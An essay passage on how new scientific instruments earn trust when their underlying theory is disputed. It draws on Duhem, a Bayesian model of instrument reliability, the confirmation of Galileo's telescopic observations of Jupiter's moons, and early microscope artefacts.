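# Trusting new scientific instruments when the theory behind them is disputed

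## How an instrument's readings come to depend on theory

A scientific instrument turns something people cannot perceive, or cannot perceive finely enough, into something they can read, such as the position of a needle, an image or a number. Its target is the thing or quantity it is supposed to detect or measure, and its response model is the account of how the target produces the reading. For a mercury thermometer, the target is temperature, and the response model says that mercury expands by a known amount as it warms. Most instruments in daily use have long track records, and their users seldom think about the response model. A new instrument has no such record, so people who trust it do so largely because they accept a theory of how it works. Sometimes that theory, or even the existence of the target, is in dispute.

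Astronomers faced this problem with the telescope in the seventeenth century, as did physicists with gravitational-wave detectors in the twentieth. It now arises for instruments and analyses that AI systems design.

Philosophers call an observation or reading theory-laden when it depends on theoretical assumptions. Norwood Hanson wrote in 1958 that seeing is a theory-laden undertaking, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009) extends the point to equipment. A thermometer reading is evidence of a patient's temperature only if thermometers of that type, used in that way, indicate temperature well enough. Every reading is theory-laden in this sense, even if the person taking it has never thought about the assumptions behind it.

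### From a nerve to a number

Hermann von Helmholtz, the nineteenth-century German physicist and physiologist, wanted to know how fast an impulse travels along a motor nerve, but the time involved was far too short for anyone to perceive. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the experiment, he put an electrode into one end of a nerve fibre whose other end was attached to a bit of muscle. Current from a coil set off the impulse, and the muscle contracted when the impulse arrived. To time the interval, Helmholtz had current from the coil deflect the needle of a galvanometer, an instrument that responds to electric current, and took the size of the deflection as a measure of how long the current had flowed. He then divided the length of the nerve by that time to get the impulse's speed.

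Helmholtz's measurement depends on assumptions at every stage. In the device, the needle's deflection has to be proportional to the duration of the current. In the preparation, a nerve with an electrode in it has to conduct much as an undisturbed nerve does. In the analysis, Helmholtz had to either treat the contraction as the moment the signal reached the muscle or allow for the muscle's own delay. The final figure doesn't show these assumptions, but if one of them is badly wrong, the figure is wrong too, however carefully Helmholtz read the needle.

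Preparation is often the messiest part. When Bernard Katz recorded electrical activity in nerves in the twentieth century, the values shifted with the position of the electrodes, the damage from inserting them and the slow decay of the nerve. They also shifted when his teacher, A. V. Hill, walked heavily on the stairs outside. A jump caused by a footstep is an artefact, a feature that comes from the instrument, the preparation or the analysis rather than from the target. Katz could easily recognise the footsteps, but a sudden jump in a recording of brain waves is harder to identify, because stray electricity in the room can look much like brain activity.

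Some readings need a far longer analysis than Helmholtz's. In functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), the researcher sees only a picture of the brain with coloured patches that represent levels of neural activity. To produce it, magnetic pulses bring protons in the blood and tissue into step, and the protons give off radio signals. These signals fade at different rates in oxygen-rich and oxygen-poor blood, so software can estimate the oxygen level at each location. Using oxygen levels to measure neural activity also requires assuming that blood just downstream of active neurons carries more oxygen than blood near resting ones.

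Machine learning moves theoretical assumptions more than it removes them. A learned instrument gets from data to result using a model fitted to examples, rather than one derived from physics. Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024) argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that people can build such a model with rather little theory of the subject, but rely on theory when they apply it and interpret its output.

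### Which part to blame

Many steps separate the thing being measured from the number an instrument reports, so when a reading contradicts a prediction, the error could lie in several places. The French physicist Pierre Duhem gave the classic statement of this problem in *Physical Theory and Experiment*. He argued that physicists work with two kinds of apparatus at once, a physical one made of glass and metal and a schematic one built from theory, which is the one they reason about. They need theory both to adjust the physical apparatus and to interpret what it shows. So when a prediction fails, they learn that at least one of the propositions they relied on is false, but the experiment doesn't show which.

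Duhem's example comes from optics. F. E. Neumann had assumed that in polarized light the vibration runs parallel to the plane of polarization. O. Wiener tested this by making a beam interfere with its own reflection from a glass plate. If Neumann was right, light and dark bands should have appeared. They did not, and Wiener concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had used a photographic plate, and to read it he assumed that its coating reacts more strongly where the light is more intense, and that intensity depends on the mean kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that the same photographic result is consistent with Neumann's assumption if intensity depends on potential energy instead.

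Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to judge an illness from its effects on the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and test each wheel. He still did not think physicists could believe whatever they liked. In his view, "good sense" settles disputes over which assumption is wrong, though it works slowly and differently in different people. Jean-Baptiste Biot, for example, gave up the particle theory of light after Léon Foucault found that light travels faster in air than in water, although Biot could logically have kept repairing the theory. Much of what scientists have since done to check new instruments consists of finding one assumption that they can test by itself.

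### Three kinds of dependence

Which wheel needs testing depends on what people are disputing, and arguments over instruments tend to run three situations together.

Sometimes *the device works by disputed physics*. Nobody in the eighteenth century doubted that things are hotter or colder, but thermometers with different liquids disagreed between the freezing and boiling points of water. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, lecture notes on the philosopher Hasok Chang's book of that name, when a mercury thermometer read 50 °C, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26. To find out which liquid expands in step with temperature, one would already have to know the temperature. In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to avoid this problem by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating the temperature the mixture should have. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees,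 on a scale with 80 degrees between freezing and boiling, mercury read 38.6 and water 19.2, which favoured mercury. But the calculation assumed that equal amounts of heat always warm water by equal steps, and John Dalton, who held a different theory of heat, rejected that assumption.

In other disputes, *the target's existence is in question*. The chemist Joseph Priestley tested gases by running a sample into a tube over water, adding nitric oxide and noting how far the water level changed. He took the change as a measure of phlogiston, the substance that burning bodies were supposed to release. Antoine Lavoisier, who learned the method from Priestley, came to treat it as a measure of oxygen, which Priestley did not believe in. Both men reported the same water levels and neither disputed the tube, so more careful readings would not have settled their disagreement.

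Sometimes *the analysis assumes the theory under test*. In 2019 the Event Horizon Telescope, a network of radio telescopes spread across the Earth, published an image of the centre of the galaxy M87, showing a dark region inside a bright ring. The collaboration also estimated the mass of the object there in three ways, and all three gave about 6.5 billion times the mass of the Sun. Doboszewski and Elder (2025), in *How Theory-laden are Observations of Black Holes?*, point out that all three drew on simulations that assume a black hole of the kind general relativity describes. Their agreement is therefore no evidence for the assumption, because if it were wrong, all three estimates would share the error.

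### When the dependence is circular

Dependence on theory is not always a defect. Doboszewski and Elder call an inference circular when an assumption plays a constitutive part in a measurement and somebody then uses the outcome as evidence for that same assumption. They borrow a toy case from the philosopher Allan Franklin, in which a mercury thermometer is used to test whether substances expand when heated. On its own, the test is circular, since the thermometer works only if mercury expands. Calibrating the thermometer, which means measuring how it responds to known temperatures, removes the circularity because a different kind of thermometer can supply those temperatures.

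Kosso (1998), in *Observation*, describes the general condition as independence, meaning that the theories that support an observation need not include the theory it is testing. An instrument may therefore depend on a great deal of theory without harm, provided nobody in the dispute contests that theory. Helmholtz's galvanometer depended on the physics of electric currents, which had no bearing on whether nerves conduct quickly or slowly. Circularity also depends on how the results are used. It is a concern for an astronomer who wants to use the M87 results to show that the object is a black hole, but may not be for one who already accepts that and wants to know how gas falls into it.

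Assuming the theory under test can be harmless if the results could still contradict it. Robert Millikan assumed that electric charge comes in equal units when he measured the charge on tiny oil drops, but the drops could still have shown charges of every size. On 16 April 1912, however, he wrote "Publish" beside the data for one drop, then calculated a value that disagreed with the others, wrote "Won't work" and never published it. Even when an experiment's design allows for a contrary result, an experimenter can prevent one by discarding readings only because they disagree with the rest.

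A check that needs hardly any of the disputed theory is better still. In 1847 Henri Victor Regnault judged each type of thermometer only by whether thermometers of that type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers did not. When an air thermometer read 350 °C, a mercury thermometer made of one kind of glass read 360.5 °C and one made of another kind read 354 °C. Two air thermometers filled to different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340 °C. The comparison required no theory of heat, only the principle that a thing has one temperature at a time. It was enough to rule out mercury for high temperatures, but it could not prove that air expands evenly, since thermometers of one type can agree with one another and still be wrong. A thermometer filled with another gas differed from the air thermometer by almost 3 degrees at 320 °C.

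James Chadwick found similar common ground in a dispute over whether certain elements, including silicon, give off charged particles under radioactive bombardment. Hans Pettersson's assistants, who watched a screen for faint flashes, reported such particles, but Ernest Rutherford's laboratory did not. Chadwick visited Pettersson's laboratory and, without telling the assistants, alternated normal runs with runs in which no particle could reach the screen. They reported flashes at nearly the same rate in both. This was a null test, a run without the thing to be detected, to see whether the procedure still reports something. Both laboratories accepted the result because its meaning did not depend on whether silicon gives off particles.

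### What one report is worth

Where the disputants have no such common ground, they can end up in what the sociologist Harry Collins called the experimenter's regress. They need to know the right result to tell whether a detector is good, but they need a good detector to find out what the right result is. Tim Elmo Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* summarises the chapter in which Collins drew this idea from Joseph Weber's search for gravitational waves.

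Probability theory can show how much weight somebody in that position should give a report. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann worked out the general model in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments* (2002). They treat the truth of a hypothesis and the reliability of the instrument as two separate uncertainties, and a report changes belief in both. In the simplest version, a reliable instrument is always right and an unreliable one reports at random. In the example below, the reliable instrument occasionally makes mistakes.

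Suppose a person assigns a probability of 0.10 to the target existing and 0.50 to the instrument being reliable, and treats the two as independent. A reliable instrument gives a positive report with probability 0.95 if the target exists and 0.05 if it does not. An unreliable one gives a positive report half the time whether or not the target exists. A single positive report could then have come about in four ways, because the target may or may not exist and the instrument may or may not be reliable.

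| Target | Instrument | Probability beforehand | Chance of a positive report | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | reliable | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.0475 |
| present | unreliable | 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.0250 |
| absent | reliable | 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.0225 |
| absent | unreliable | 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.2250 |

The products add up to 0.32, the overall probability of a positive report. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a hypothesis is its share of that total. The target is present in the first two rows, so the probability that it is present becomes (0.0475 + 0.0250) / 0.32, or about 0.23. The instrument is reliable in the first and third rows, so the probability that it is reliable becomes (0.0475 + 0.0225) / 0.32, or about 0.22. The report has more than doubled the first probability and cut the second by more than half. On these numbers, suspecting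 the detector after a surprising detection is correct and need not be a sign of stubbornness.

Separate evidence that the instrument is reliable would raise belief in the target more than additional reports would. If earlier tests had already raised the probability that the instrument is reliable to 0.95, the same report would raise belief in the target from 0.10 to about 0.59, and trust in the instrument would fall only to 0.84. Without those tests, a second positive report from the same instrument would bring belief in the target to about 0.34, if its errors are independent from one run to the next. A positive report from a second instrument, equally doubtful but with unrelated faults, would bring it to about 0.44.

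The regress shows up in the same arithmetic. Suppose a believer starts with 0.90 for the target and, like the sceptic, 0.50 for the instrument. After the positive report, the believer's trust in the instrument rises to 0.63, while the sceptic's falls to 0.22. Each has judged the instrument by whether it gave the expected answer, so they now disagree about the instrument as well as the target. Suppose instead that they first run a known-target test, using the instrument on objects whose properties they can both check another way. A reliable instrument gets each object right with probability 0.95 and an unreliable one with probability 0.50, so each correct answer multiplies the odds of reliability by 1.9. Five correct answers in a row raise both people's trust in the instrument from 0.50 to 0.96, whatever either of them thinks about the disputed target.

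The example understates the problem with bad instruments in one respect. It treats an unreliable instrument as a randomizer, whose errors favour no particular result, but an analysis that assumes the theory under test tends to err towards that theory. If the unreliable instrument gives a positive report 95 per cent of the time whether or not the target is there, one positive report raises belief in the target only from 0.10 to about 0.17.

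Existence and reliability are often connected, because the response model and the claim about the target belong to one larger theory. The example also leaves out this connection, which Bovens and Hartmann found is not always bad. When a hypothesis starts out improbable, a positive report can count for more if the hypothesis and the instrument's theory support each other, since it then raises belief in both. Independent support for the instrument is better when the hypothesis already looks likely. But they assume that an unreliable instrument gives random reports, so their result gives little reassurance where a shared theory would bias the reading towards the expected answer.

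Bovens and Hartmann give the example of a known-target test in which archaeologists check a dating technique on objects with dates chiselled into them. Success makes the technique more credible for an undated object, provided it works the same way on both. The model guarantees this by giving the instrument a single reliability for everything it examines, but a real instrument may work well on familiar things and fail on the one thing nobody has been able to check.

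## Testing on familiar objects: Galileo's telescope, 1609 to 1611

An obvious way to check a new instrument is to try it on something familiar. An observer can count the windows of a distant church through a telescope, then walk over and count them again. If the counts agree for one building after another, the telescope has passed a known-target test, and the observer has good reason to trust it for a church across a river that nobody can cross. The test needs no theory of lenses, but it doesn't establish whether the telescope works the same way on things nobody can reach.

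In August 1609 Galileo Galilei, who taught mathematics at the University of Padua, let Venetian senators test his telescope on familiar objects. From the city's bell towers they saw ships two hours before they became visible to the naked eye. The senators could check what they had seen by waiting for the ships to reach port. The following spring Galileo asked people to trust what a better telescope showed of the Moon and Jupiter.

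### Two lenses in a tube

Galileo built his telescope by fitting a lens into each end of a lead tube, as he explained in *Sidereus Nuncius* (*The Starry Messenger*), the short book he published in March 1610. Both lenses were flat on one side. On the other side, the front lens bulged outwards and the eye lens curved inwards. The front lens bends light from a distant object towards a focus, and the eye lens straightens the rays before they reach that point. The rays then enter the eye at a wider angle than they would without the telescope, so the object looks larger. The magnification is the focal length of the front lens divided by that of the eye lens, so focal lengths of 100 and 5 centimetres make an object look twenty times as wide.

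Telescopes made with lenses from a spectacle-maker's shop magnified about three times at most. Galileo ground his own lenses and reached a magnification of twenty within about four months. He warned readers that a weaker telescope would not show them what he had seen, and he told them how to check theirs. They should draw two circles, one twenty times as wide as the other, and fix both to the same wall, then look at the small circle through the telescope with one eye and at the large one with the other. If the circles look the same size, the telescope magnifies twenty times.

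That is also a known-target test, but it tests only magnification. It can't reveal whether a telescope also shows things that aren't there, as early telescopes did. The historian Mario Biagioli's *Replication or Monopoly?* lists their faults as a narrow field of view, double images, coloured fringes, and blurring that worsened towards the edge. Someone who looked for a few minutes could reasonably take any small spot of light for an artefact.

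The telescopes were also hard to use. Galileo found that the observer's pulse and breathing shook a hand-held tube enough to spoil the view, even when it rested against a wall. He got a sharper image by covering the outer part of the front lens, where the glass was least regular in shape, but he left this tip out of the book. Even Galileo missed some of Jupiter's moons. His translator, Albert Van Helden, notes that the outermost moon lay outside Galileo's field of view on one of his first nights observing the planet, and that on another he lost one moon in the planet's glare and mistook two others for a single star.

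### Moons or spots

Galileo first saw Jupiter's moons on 7 January 1610, as three small stars in a line with the planet, two to the east and one to the west. He took them for fixed stars. The next night all three were to the west. He supposed that Jupiter had moved past them, although his astronomical tables showed it moving the other way. Clouds hid the sky on the 9th. On the 10th he saw only two stars, both to the east. On the 11th there were again two to the east, but farther from the planet, and one now looked much larger than the other. He then decided that they were planets nobody had seen before. He found a fourth on the 13th.

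Galileo could have published earlier, and he feared that somebody else would publish first, but he kept recording the positions of Jupiter's moons until 2 March, less than two weeks before the book came off the press. By Biagioli's count, the book describes more than sixty arrangements of the moons over 44 almost consecutive nights, and these descriptions fill about 40 per cent of the text.

Galileo reported that the Moon had mountains and valleys and that four moons circled Jupiter. These claims were hard to accept for followers of Aristotle, including most university philosophers, because Aristotle held that the heavenly bodies were perfect spheres of a special substance and all circled the Earth. Jupiter's moons also weakened a standard objection to Copernicus, who had put the Sun at the centre. Critics had asked how the Earth could travel round the Sun without losing its Moon, but every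 theory had Jupiter moving, and Jupiter kept its moons.

One of Galileo's colleagues at Padua, the philosopher Cesare Cremonini, refused to look through the telescope, reportedly because he feared it would give him a headache. Biagioli thinks Cremonini was protecting his career, because an expert on Aristotle could lose a good deal by spending weeks observing and had little to gain.

On 24 and 25 April 1610, Galileo stopped in Bologna on his way home from Florence and let a group of people try his telescope, including Giovanni Magini, the professor of mathematics there, and his assistant, a young Bohemian named Martin Horky. Horky made a cast of the front lens, probably while Galileo was asleep. He then wrote to Johannes Kepler, the imperial mathematician in Prague, that the instrument worked wonderfully on things on Earth but badly in the sky, where it showed fixed stars double. According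 to IMSS's *Martin Horky* (2008), a short biography from the history of science museum in Florence, Horky and Magini concluded that the supposed planets were an optical illusion.

Horky soon published a pamphlet against Galileo that unintentionally supplied some of the best evidence in Galileo's favor. He wrote that he had seen two very small spots near Jupiter on 24 April and four on the 25th. Galileo's private log records the same arrangements for those nights, and Kepler noticed the match when he compared Horky's report with positions Galileo had sent him. So Horky had seen what Galileo saw, and they disagreed only about what caused the spots. Two nights were too few to settle that. Galileo left on the 26th, probably because he had to be back in Padua to teach.

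### The confirmations of 1610

Kepler had already endorsed Galileo's discoveries in a long letter dated 19 April, which was soon published. He admitted that he might seem rash to do so without having seen them himself. His best clear telescope magnified ten times, which was enough to show the roughness of the Moon but not Jupiter's moons. History Today's *Galileo's Telescopes* attributes his confidence to his being a Copernican, like Galileo. If so, his letter shows what he was ready to believe but adds little to the case for the telescope.

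More useful support came from people who saw the moons for themselves.

| When | Who | Telescope |
|---|---|---|
| May 1610 | Antonio Santini, a merchant in Venice | his own |
| 30 August to 9 September 1610 | Kepler, in Prague | made by Galileo for the Elector of Cologne |
| October 1610 | Thomas Harriot, in England | not from Galileo |
| November 1610 | Nicolas Peiresc and Joseph Gaultier, in France | not from Galileo |
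| November and December 1610 | Jesuit mathematicians, in Rome | one built by a member of the group, one from Santini |

Kepler guarded against suggestion by observing with companions, each of whom drew what he saw without showing the others until they compared drawings. Their agreement is good evidence that nobody was imagining the spots. However, they all used the same telescope, so a fault in its lenses would have misled them all in the same way.

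The Roman Jesuits mattered most to Galileo. Their leader, Christoph Clavius, had helped to reform the calendar and was one of the most respected mathematicians in Catholic Europe. *„Nyní jsem hvězdným poslem já“* (Ledvoňová, 2016), a Czech study of the Jesuits' response, describes months of failure. Their first telescope, made by Paolo Lembo, showed the uneven surface of the Moon and many new stars but not Jupiter's moons. In October Galileo heard from a friend that Clavius had laughed at the four moons. Clavius supposedly said that someone would have to build a spyglass that made them first and then showed them. One historian doubts that he said it, but the joke expresses the artefact hypothesis.

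By late November the Jesuits had two good telescopes and had seen objects near Jupiter, but Clavius wrote that they were not sure whether these were planets. From 28 November they recorded the objects' positions night after night. On 17 December Clavius sent Galileo diagrams and said that the objects could not be fixed stars, because they changed position relative to Jupiter. Mark Welser, a German correspondent who had refused to believe in the moons, later said that Clavius had removed his last doubts.

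In April 1611 Cardinal Robert Bellarmine asked the Jesuit mathematicians about Galileo's discoveries. They answered within days and confirmed Jupiter's moons. They also confirmed that Venus has phases like the Moon's, which Galileo had discovered after his book came out. They were more cautious about whether the whole Milky Way consisted of stars. Saturn looked oblong to them, and they could not make out the three separate bodies Galileo had reported.

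They disagreed among themselves about the Moon. The younger men accepted that it had mountains. Clavius accepted the telescope's image but preferred to think that the Moon was smooth and denser in some parts than in others, so that it took up sunlight unevenly. The Edward Worth Library's *Galileo and the Telescope* reproduces a passage from his 1611 astronomy textbook in which he wrote that a crescent Moon appears "remarkably fractured and rough" through the telescope, and called Galileo's book reliable.

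### The case against extending the test

Horky's complaint that the telescope worked on Earth but deceived in the sky can be turned into a serious argument. Tests on familiar objects support a conclusion about a new object only if it resembles them in every respect that affects the instrument. In 1610 there were two reasons to doubt that objects in the sky met this condition. Most universities taught a physics in which the heavens consisted of a different substance and followed different laws, so nobody could assume that light from there would behave like light from a ship. And no accepted theory explained how the telescope worked, so nobody could list the respects that mattered. Galileo claimed to have built his first telescope from the science of refraction, but Van Helden notes that the optics of the day could have given him little guidance. He never published the full theory that he promised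 in his book.

The argument holds without Aristotle's physics. A faint stray image would be invisible against a church in daylight, which is large and has light and dark parts, but beside a bright point on a black background it would look like a small star. The telescope could therefore pass every test on buildings and still show false companions beside Jupiter. A lamp on a distant hill at night would have been a fairer known target than a church.

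In *Against Method*, first published in 1975, the philosopher Paul Feyerabend (1993) made this gap part of a general attack on the idea that science advances by following rules. He points out that Galileo needed the telescope to deal with observations that counted against Copernicus. If Copernicus was right, Mars should look about sixty times as large at its nearest as at its farthest, and to the naked eye it plainly doesn't. Through the telescope, the change looked much closer to what the theory required. But Galileo gave no theoretical reason to expect the telescope to show the sky accurately, and its success on Earth could not justify that expectation. People can recognise and ignore the faults in a telescope's image of a tower because they know what a tower looks like from nearby, but they had no such knowledge of Jupiter.

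Feyerabend adds that the early observations were confused. One engraving in *Sidereus Nuncius* shows a huge round crater near the middle of the Moon that no modern observer can find at that size. He concludes that Galileo used one doubtful idea, that telescopes show the sky as it is, to support another, that the Earth moves, and won people over with propaganda. Feyerabend did not mean this as a criticism of Galileo, because he thought that a new theory often has to survive this way until better evidence arrives, and that strict rules of method would have made scientists abandon it.

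He was right that tests on familiar objects could not by themselves justify trusting the telescope in the sky, and that nobody had a worked-out theory of the telescope in the spring of 1610. The crater is weaker evidence. Van Helden calls it an obvious exaggeration of a real feature, probably the crater Albategnius, and Stillman Drake, one of Galileo's biographers, thought Galileo had enlarged it to show the light and shadow clearly. If so, the fault was in the drawing rather than the telescope. The larger question is whether Galileo and his supporters had any good reason, other than a theory of lenses, to trust what they saw in the sky.

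### What the motion of the moons ruled out

The movement of the spots near Jupiter was evidence that the telescope was not producing them. If a flaw in the glass had produced them, they would have stayed in the same place whenever the observer pointed the same telescope at Jupiter in the same way. Luca Valerio, a mathematician in Rome, made this argument in May 1611, writing that a cause that stays the same cannot keep producing different effects. On one evening he had seen three of the spots to the west of Jupiter and one to the east, and on other evenings they were in quite different positions.

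The spots moved in a regular way, staying close to one line through Jupiter and within certain distances of the planet. No two ever appeared together at the greatest distance, but two, three or all four sometimes crowded close to Jupiter. Galileo inferred that they travelled in circles of different sizes, and that those on smaller circles went round faster. He could already say that the outermost took about half a month, and the modern figure is 16 days and 18 hours. In April 1612 he published periods for all four that were very close to modern values (Vanin, 2022, *On Simon Mayr's (Marius) alleged discovery of Jupiter's satellites*). With those figures, anyone with a good telescope could work out where the moons should be on the next clear night and see whether they were there.

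A flaw in the glass should also show up around other bright objects. In the same month as Valerio's letter, Galileo offered 10,000 scudi to anyone who could build a telescope that showed moons around one planet and not around others. With this wager he proposed a null test, using other planets in place of Jupiter.

Astronomers could also test the telescope on familiar objects in the sky. On 26 February 1610 Galileo began to measure the positions of Jupiter and its companions against a nearby fixed star. Over the next few nights the whole group moved past the star at the rate that astronomical tables gave for Jupiter. Astronomers had compiled those tables from naked-eye observations, so they could check this result without a telescope. They could make a similar comparison with the Pleiades, a cluster in which most people can see six stars with the naked eye. The telescope showed those six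 and about forty others.

None of these arguments requires a theory of lenses or assumes that the Earth moves. They also resolve the doubt about stray images, which a daylight test on a church could not. Feyerabend's dilemma therefore doesn't hold for Jupiter's moons. Observers had no theory of the telescope and couldn't visit Jupiter, but they could work out how an artefact ought to behave and see that the spots behaved differently.

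Galileo again relied on change over time to argue that the Moon has mountains. Small dark patches always had their dark side towards the Sun and a bright rim on the other side. Bright points appeared in the dark part of the Moon, grew, and joined the lit part two or three hours later. These changes followed the angle of the sunlight, so the telescope could hardly be producing them. This did not establish what was changing, so Galileo also compared the Moon with the Earth, where the rising Sun lights the peaks while the valleys are still dark. The comparison is strong because Clavius's patches of different density would have had to look like shadows at every angle of the Sun. But the mountains were still an inference about the Moon, and no further check of the telescope could have forced Clavius to accept them.

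The same telescopes gave misleading results for other features. Galileo reported that Jupiter's moons sometimes looked twice as large as at other times. He ruled out vapours in the Earth's air, since Jupiter and the nearby stars did not change, and suggested that Jupiter had a dense atmosphere which dimmed the moons when they were on the far side from us. Van Helden points out that they looked dim only when they were close to the planet, because of its glare and the telescope's poor resolution. Galileo had reasoned carefully but still mistaken an artefact of the telescope for a fact about Jupiter. He also mistook Saturn's ring for two companions because his telescope could not resolve it. Observers had to establish the telescope's reliability separately for each kind of feature, and they had least reason to trust it for details near the limit of its resolution.

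The Jesuits made the opposite mistake in November 1610, when they noticed Venus changing in size and brightness and at first blamed the telescope. They understood what they had seen only after Galileo wrote to Clavius about the phases at the end of December. They had good reason to be suspicious, since Venus is very bright and early telescopes showed bright objects poorly. The changes were credible because they followed a regular sequence as Venus moved relative to the Sun.

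### Kepler's optics

Kepler supplied the missing theory in 1611 with *Dioptrice*, which Søren Larsen translated into English in 2025. It explains how lenses form images and how two lenses work together in a tube. Kepler did not know the exact law of refraction, and *Kepler and the Telescope* examines how he managed without it. He used the rule that, at small angles, glass bends a ray by about a third of the angle at which the ray strikes it. At 10 degrees, the rule gives a bend of 3.33 degrees, and the modern law gives 3.35 for ordinary glass. At 30 degrees, the rule gives 10 and the modern law about 10.5. The rule was accurate enough for telescopes because rays pass through them at small angles.

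The source of Kepler's principles matters most for the dispute. He had used them in an earlier book to explain the human eye and single lenses, and in the dedication he says that the same foundations are enough for several lenses in one tube. The principles do not involve any claim about what Jupiter is made of or whether the Earth moves. The theory therefore meets the independence condition described in the previous section, because someone could accept it and still reject everything Galileo said about the heavens.

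It also weakens the objection that light from the sky might be different. A telescope bends light only in two pieces of glass on Earth. The eye bends light too, so anyone who trusted naked-eye astronomy already assumed that starlight passes through a lens in the ordinary way. Kepler's preface adds that starlight bends when it enters the atmosphere, an effect the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had measured near the horizon, so starlight was already known to bend in at least one earthly substance. If solid transparent spheres carried the planets, as many people believed, they would also bend the light and upset the measured positions of the stars, but astronomers found no such disturbance.

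Feyerabend knew about Kepler's optics and argued that simple tests refuted it. He targeted Kepler's rule that the eye judges an object's distance from how strongly the rays from it spread apart. When an object is at the focus of a magnifying glass, its rays leave the glass parallel, so by this rule it should look infinitely far away, but it doesn't. This counts against Kepler's account of how people judge distance. It has little bearing on Jupiter's moons, because nobody was using the telescope to judge how far away the moons looked. The argument for the moons depended on their number and their positions relative to Jupiter.

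The theory shouldn't get too much credit, because it came late. Kepler dated the dedication of *Dioptrice* 1 January 1611, two weeks after Clavius had confirmed Jupiter's moons. Santini, the Jesuits and Kepler himself had all been convinced without the theory. *Dioptrice* explained why a telescope that worked on ships had also worked on planets, which gave astronomers a better reason to rely on it for the next object.

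### How reasonable the doubters were

Historians disagree about the people who kept doubting Galileo's telescopic observations. Stillman Drake thought their arguments so silly that a modern reader could hardly take them seriously. Other historians have argued that seeing what Galileo saw took special preparation. Harriot looked at the Moon through a telescope in August 1609, some months before Galileo, and drew it as merely spotted. Samuel Edgerton suggests that Galileo recognised mountains because he had learned to draw with light and shade. Terrie Bloom suggests that Harriot could see them only after reading Galileo's book.

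Biagioli disagrees with both camps. Horky thought the moons were an illusion and still recorded them in the right places, and the Jesuits confirmed them without being Copernicans. He thinks the doubters had not looked for long enough. After two nights with a telescope that showed stars double, they had fair grounds for suspicion, and nothing in the scholarly world of 1610 obliged them to spend weeks observing. Famous Trials' *August 19, 1610*, a translated letter from Galileo to Kepler, fits this account. Galileo writes that many people in five Italian cities have seen the new planets, and complains that most remain undecided. He says one man in Venice has observed them several times and still denies that they are planets.

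Biagioli has the better evidence on Jupiter's moons, because a dot is either to the left or to the right of the planet, and people with opposite beliefs reported the same dots. The Moon is a harder case, because Harriot's drawing suggests that it takes some preparation to see a patch of light and dark as a mountain, and Clavius could describe the Moon's broken appearance without accepting the mountains. As the probability example in the previous section showed, people who thought Jupiter's moons very unlikely could also reasonably trust the telescope less after a first report of them. This is a good defence of Horky in April 1610, but a much weaker one of anyone who still called the moons an illusion the following January, after observers in four countries had seen them.

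How quickly the argument ended depends on whose agreement counts. Biagioli cautiously dates its end to Clavius's letter of 17 December 1610, nine months after Galileo's book appeared. For about two of those months, Jupiter had been too close to the Sun to observe. Van Helden has called the speed astonishing. Ledvoňová gives more weight to the Jesuits' public silence of more than a year, which she attributes to the weakness of their first telescope and their order's rules against teaching novelties. In May 1611 one of them, Odo van Maelcote, gave a public lecture in Galileo's honour. He confirmed the discoveries but declined to say whether the Moon had mountains. Some university philosophers never agreed, and Galileo had written in February 1611 that he had no hope of persuading those at Padua.

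Galileo also made replication harder than necessary. He sent good telescopes to princes and cardinals, who would not compete with him for discoveries, and withheld them from astronomers. When Kepler begged for one in August 1610, Galileo replied that his best telescope was in the Grand Duke of Tuscany's collection and that he had taken apart his lens-grinding machine to move house. When he heard in September that the Jesuits could not find the moons, he sent Clavius advice about a steadier mount but no telescope. Biagioli argues that Galileo expected others to confirm his claims easily and was trying to keep them from making the next discoveries before he did.

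The delay was probably modest. Kepler was observing with the Elector's telescope by the end of August, about five weeks after Jupiter had come back into view. The Jesuits may have lost two months. Santini, who had no training in astronomy, saw the moons without help within two months of the book's publication. Galileo's refusal to equip everyone also had a benefit that he can hardly have intended. Most confirmations came through lenses that other people had made, so they did not depend on his, although all these telescopes still used the same combination of a convex front lens and a concave eye lens.

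## Comparing methods that fail in different ways: artefacts under the microscope

Microscopists often had dead specimens, so they could not watch for movement as astronomers did with Jupiter's moons. They also could not go inside a bacterium to see what was there. When they doubted a feature, they could change the lens, the preparation of the specimen, or the physical principle, for instance by forming the image with electrons instead of light. A feature of the specimen should still appear after the change, while one produced by the original lens or chemical should disappear once it is no longer used.

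The comparison is informative only if the methods are independent, meaning that their likely errors have different causes. Kepler's companions drew Jupiter's moons separately, but they all looked through the same lenses, so a flaw in the lenses could have misled them all. Even when methods are independent, one may show a feature that another does not. The second may have removed an artefact or missed something real.

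### Globules in every tissue

In 1823 the French zoologist Henri Milne-Edwards reported that all animal tissues consisted of globules, tiny spheres about 1/300 of a millimetre across. Others had described globules in muscle, nerve and brain, and some thought muscle fibres were rows of blood particles that had lost their colour.

Hewson (1773), in *On the Figure and Composition of the Red Particles of the Blood*, wrote that nearly everyone since the Dutch microscopist Antonie van Leeuwenhoek had taken the red particles for spheres, so most physiology books called them red globules. Hewson found that their shape depended on the preparation. The particles were flat when he diluted blood with serum, its own liquid part, but swelled into spheres when he used water.

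Lenses could also make things look round. A simple lens bends blue light more than red, which puts coloured fringes around objects. It also focuses light from its edge closer to the lens than light from its centre, so a point becomes a bright spot with a halo. Covering the edge reduces the halo, but light spreads out as it passes through the smaller opening, so the point becomes a small disc instead. The blur is round because the lens is round, and its size depends mainly on the lens. Through such a microscope, a rough fibre can look like a string of beads.

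Joseph Jackson Lister, a London wine merchant who studied optics in his spare time, designed a microscope that corrected much of this. Its lenses paired a convex piece of one kind of glass with a concave piece of another, so that their errors largely cancelled. *A History of Science* calls it the "perfected microscope". Lister and the physician Thomas Hodgkin used it to examine blood and other tissues. Wellcome Collection's *Papers on the observations made using Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope* lists the two papers that resulted in 1827.

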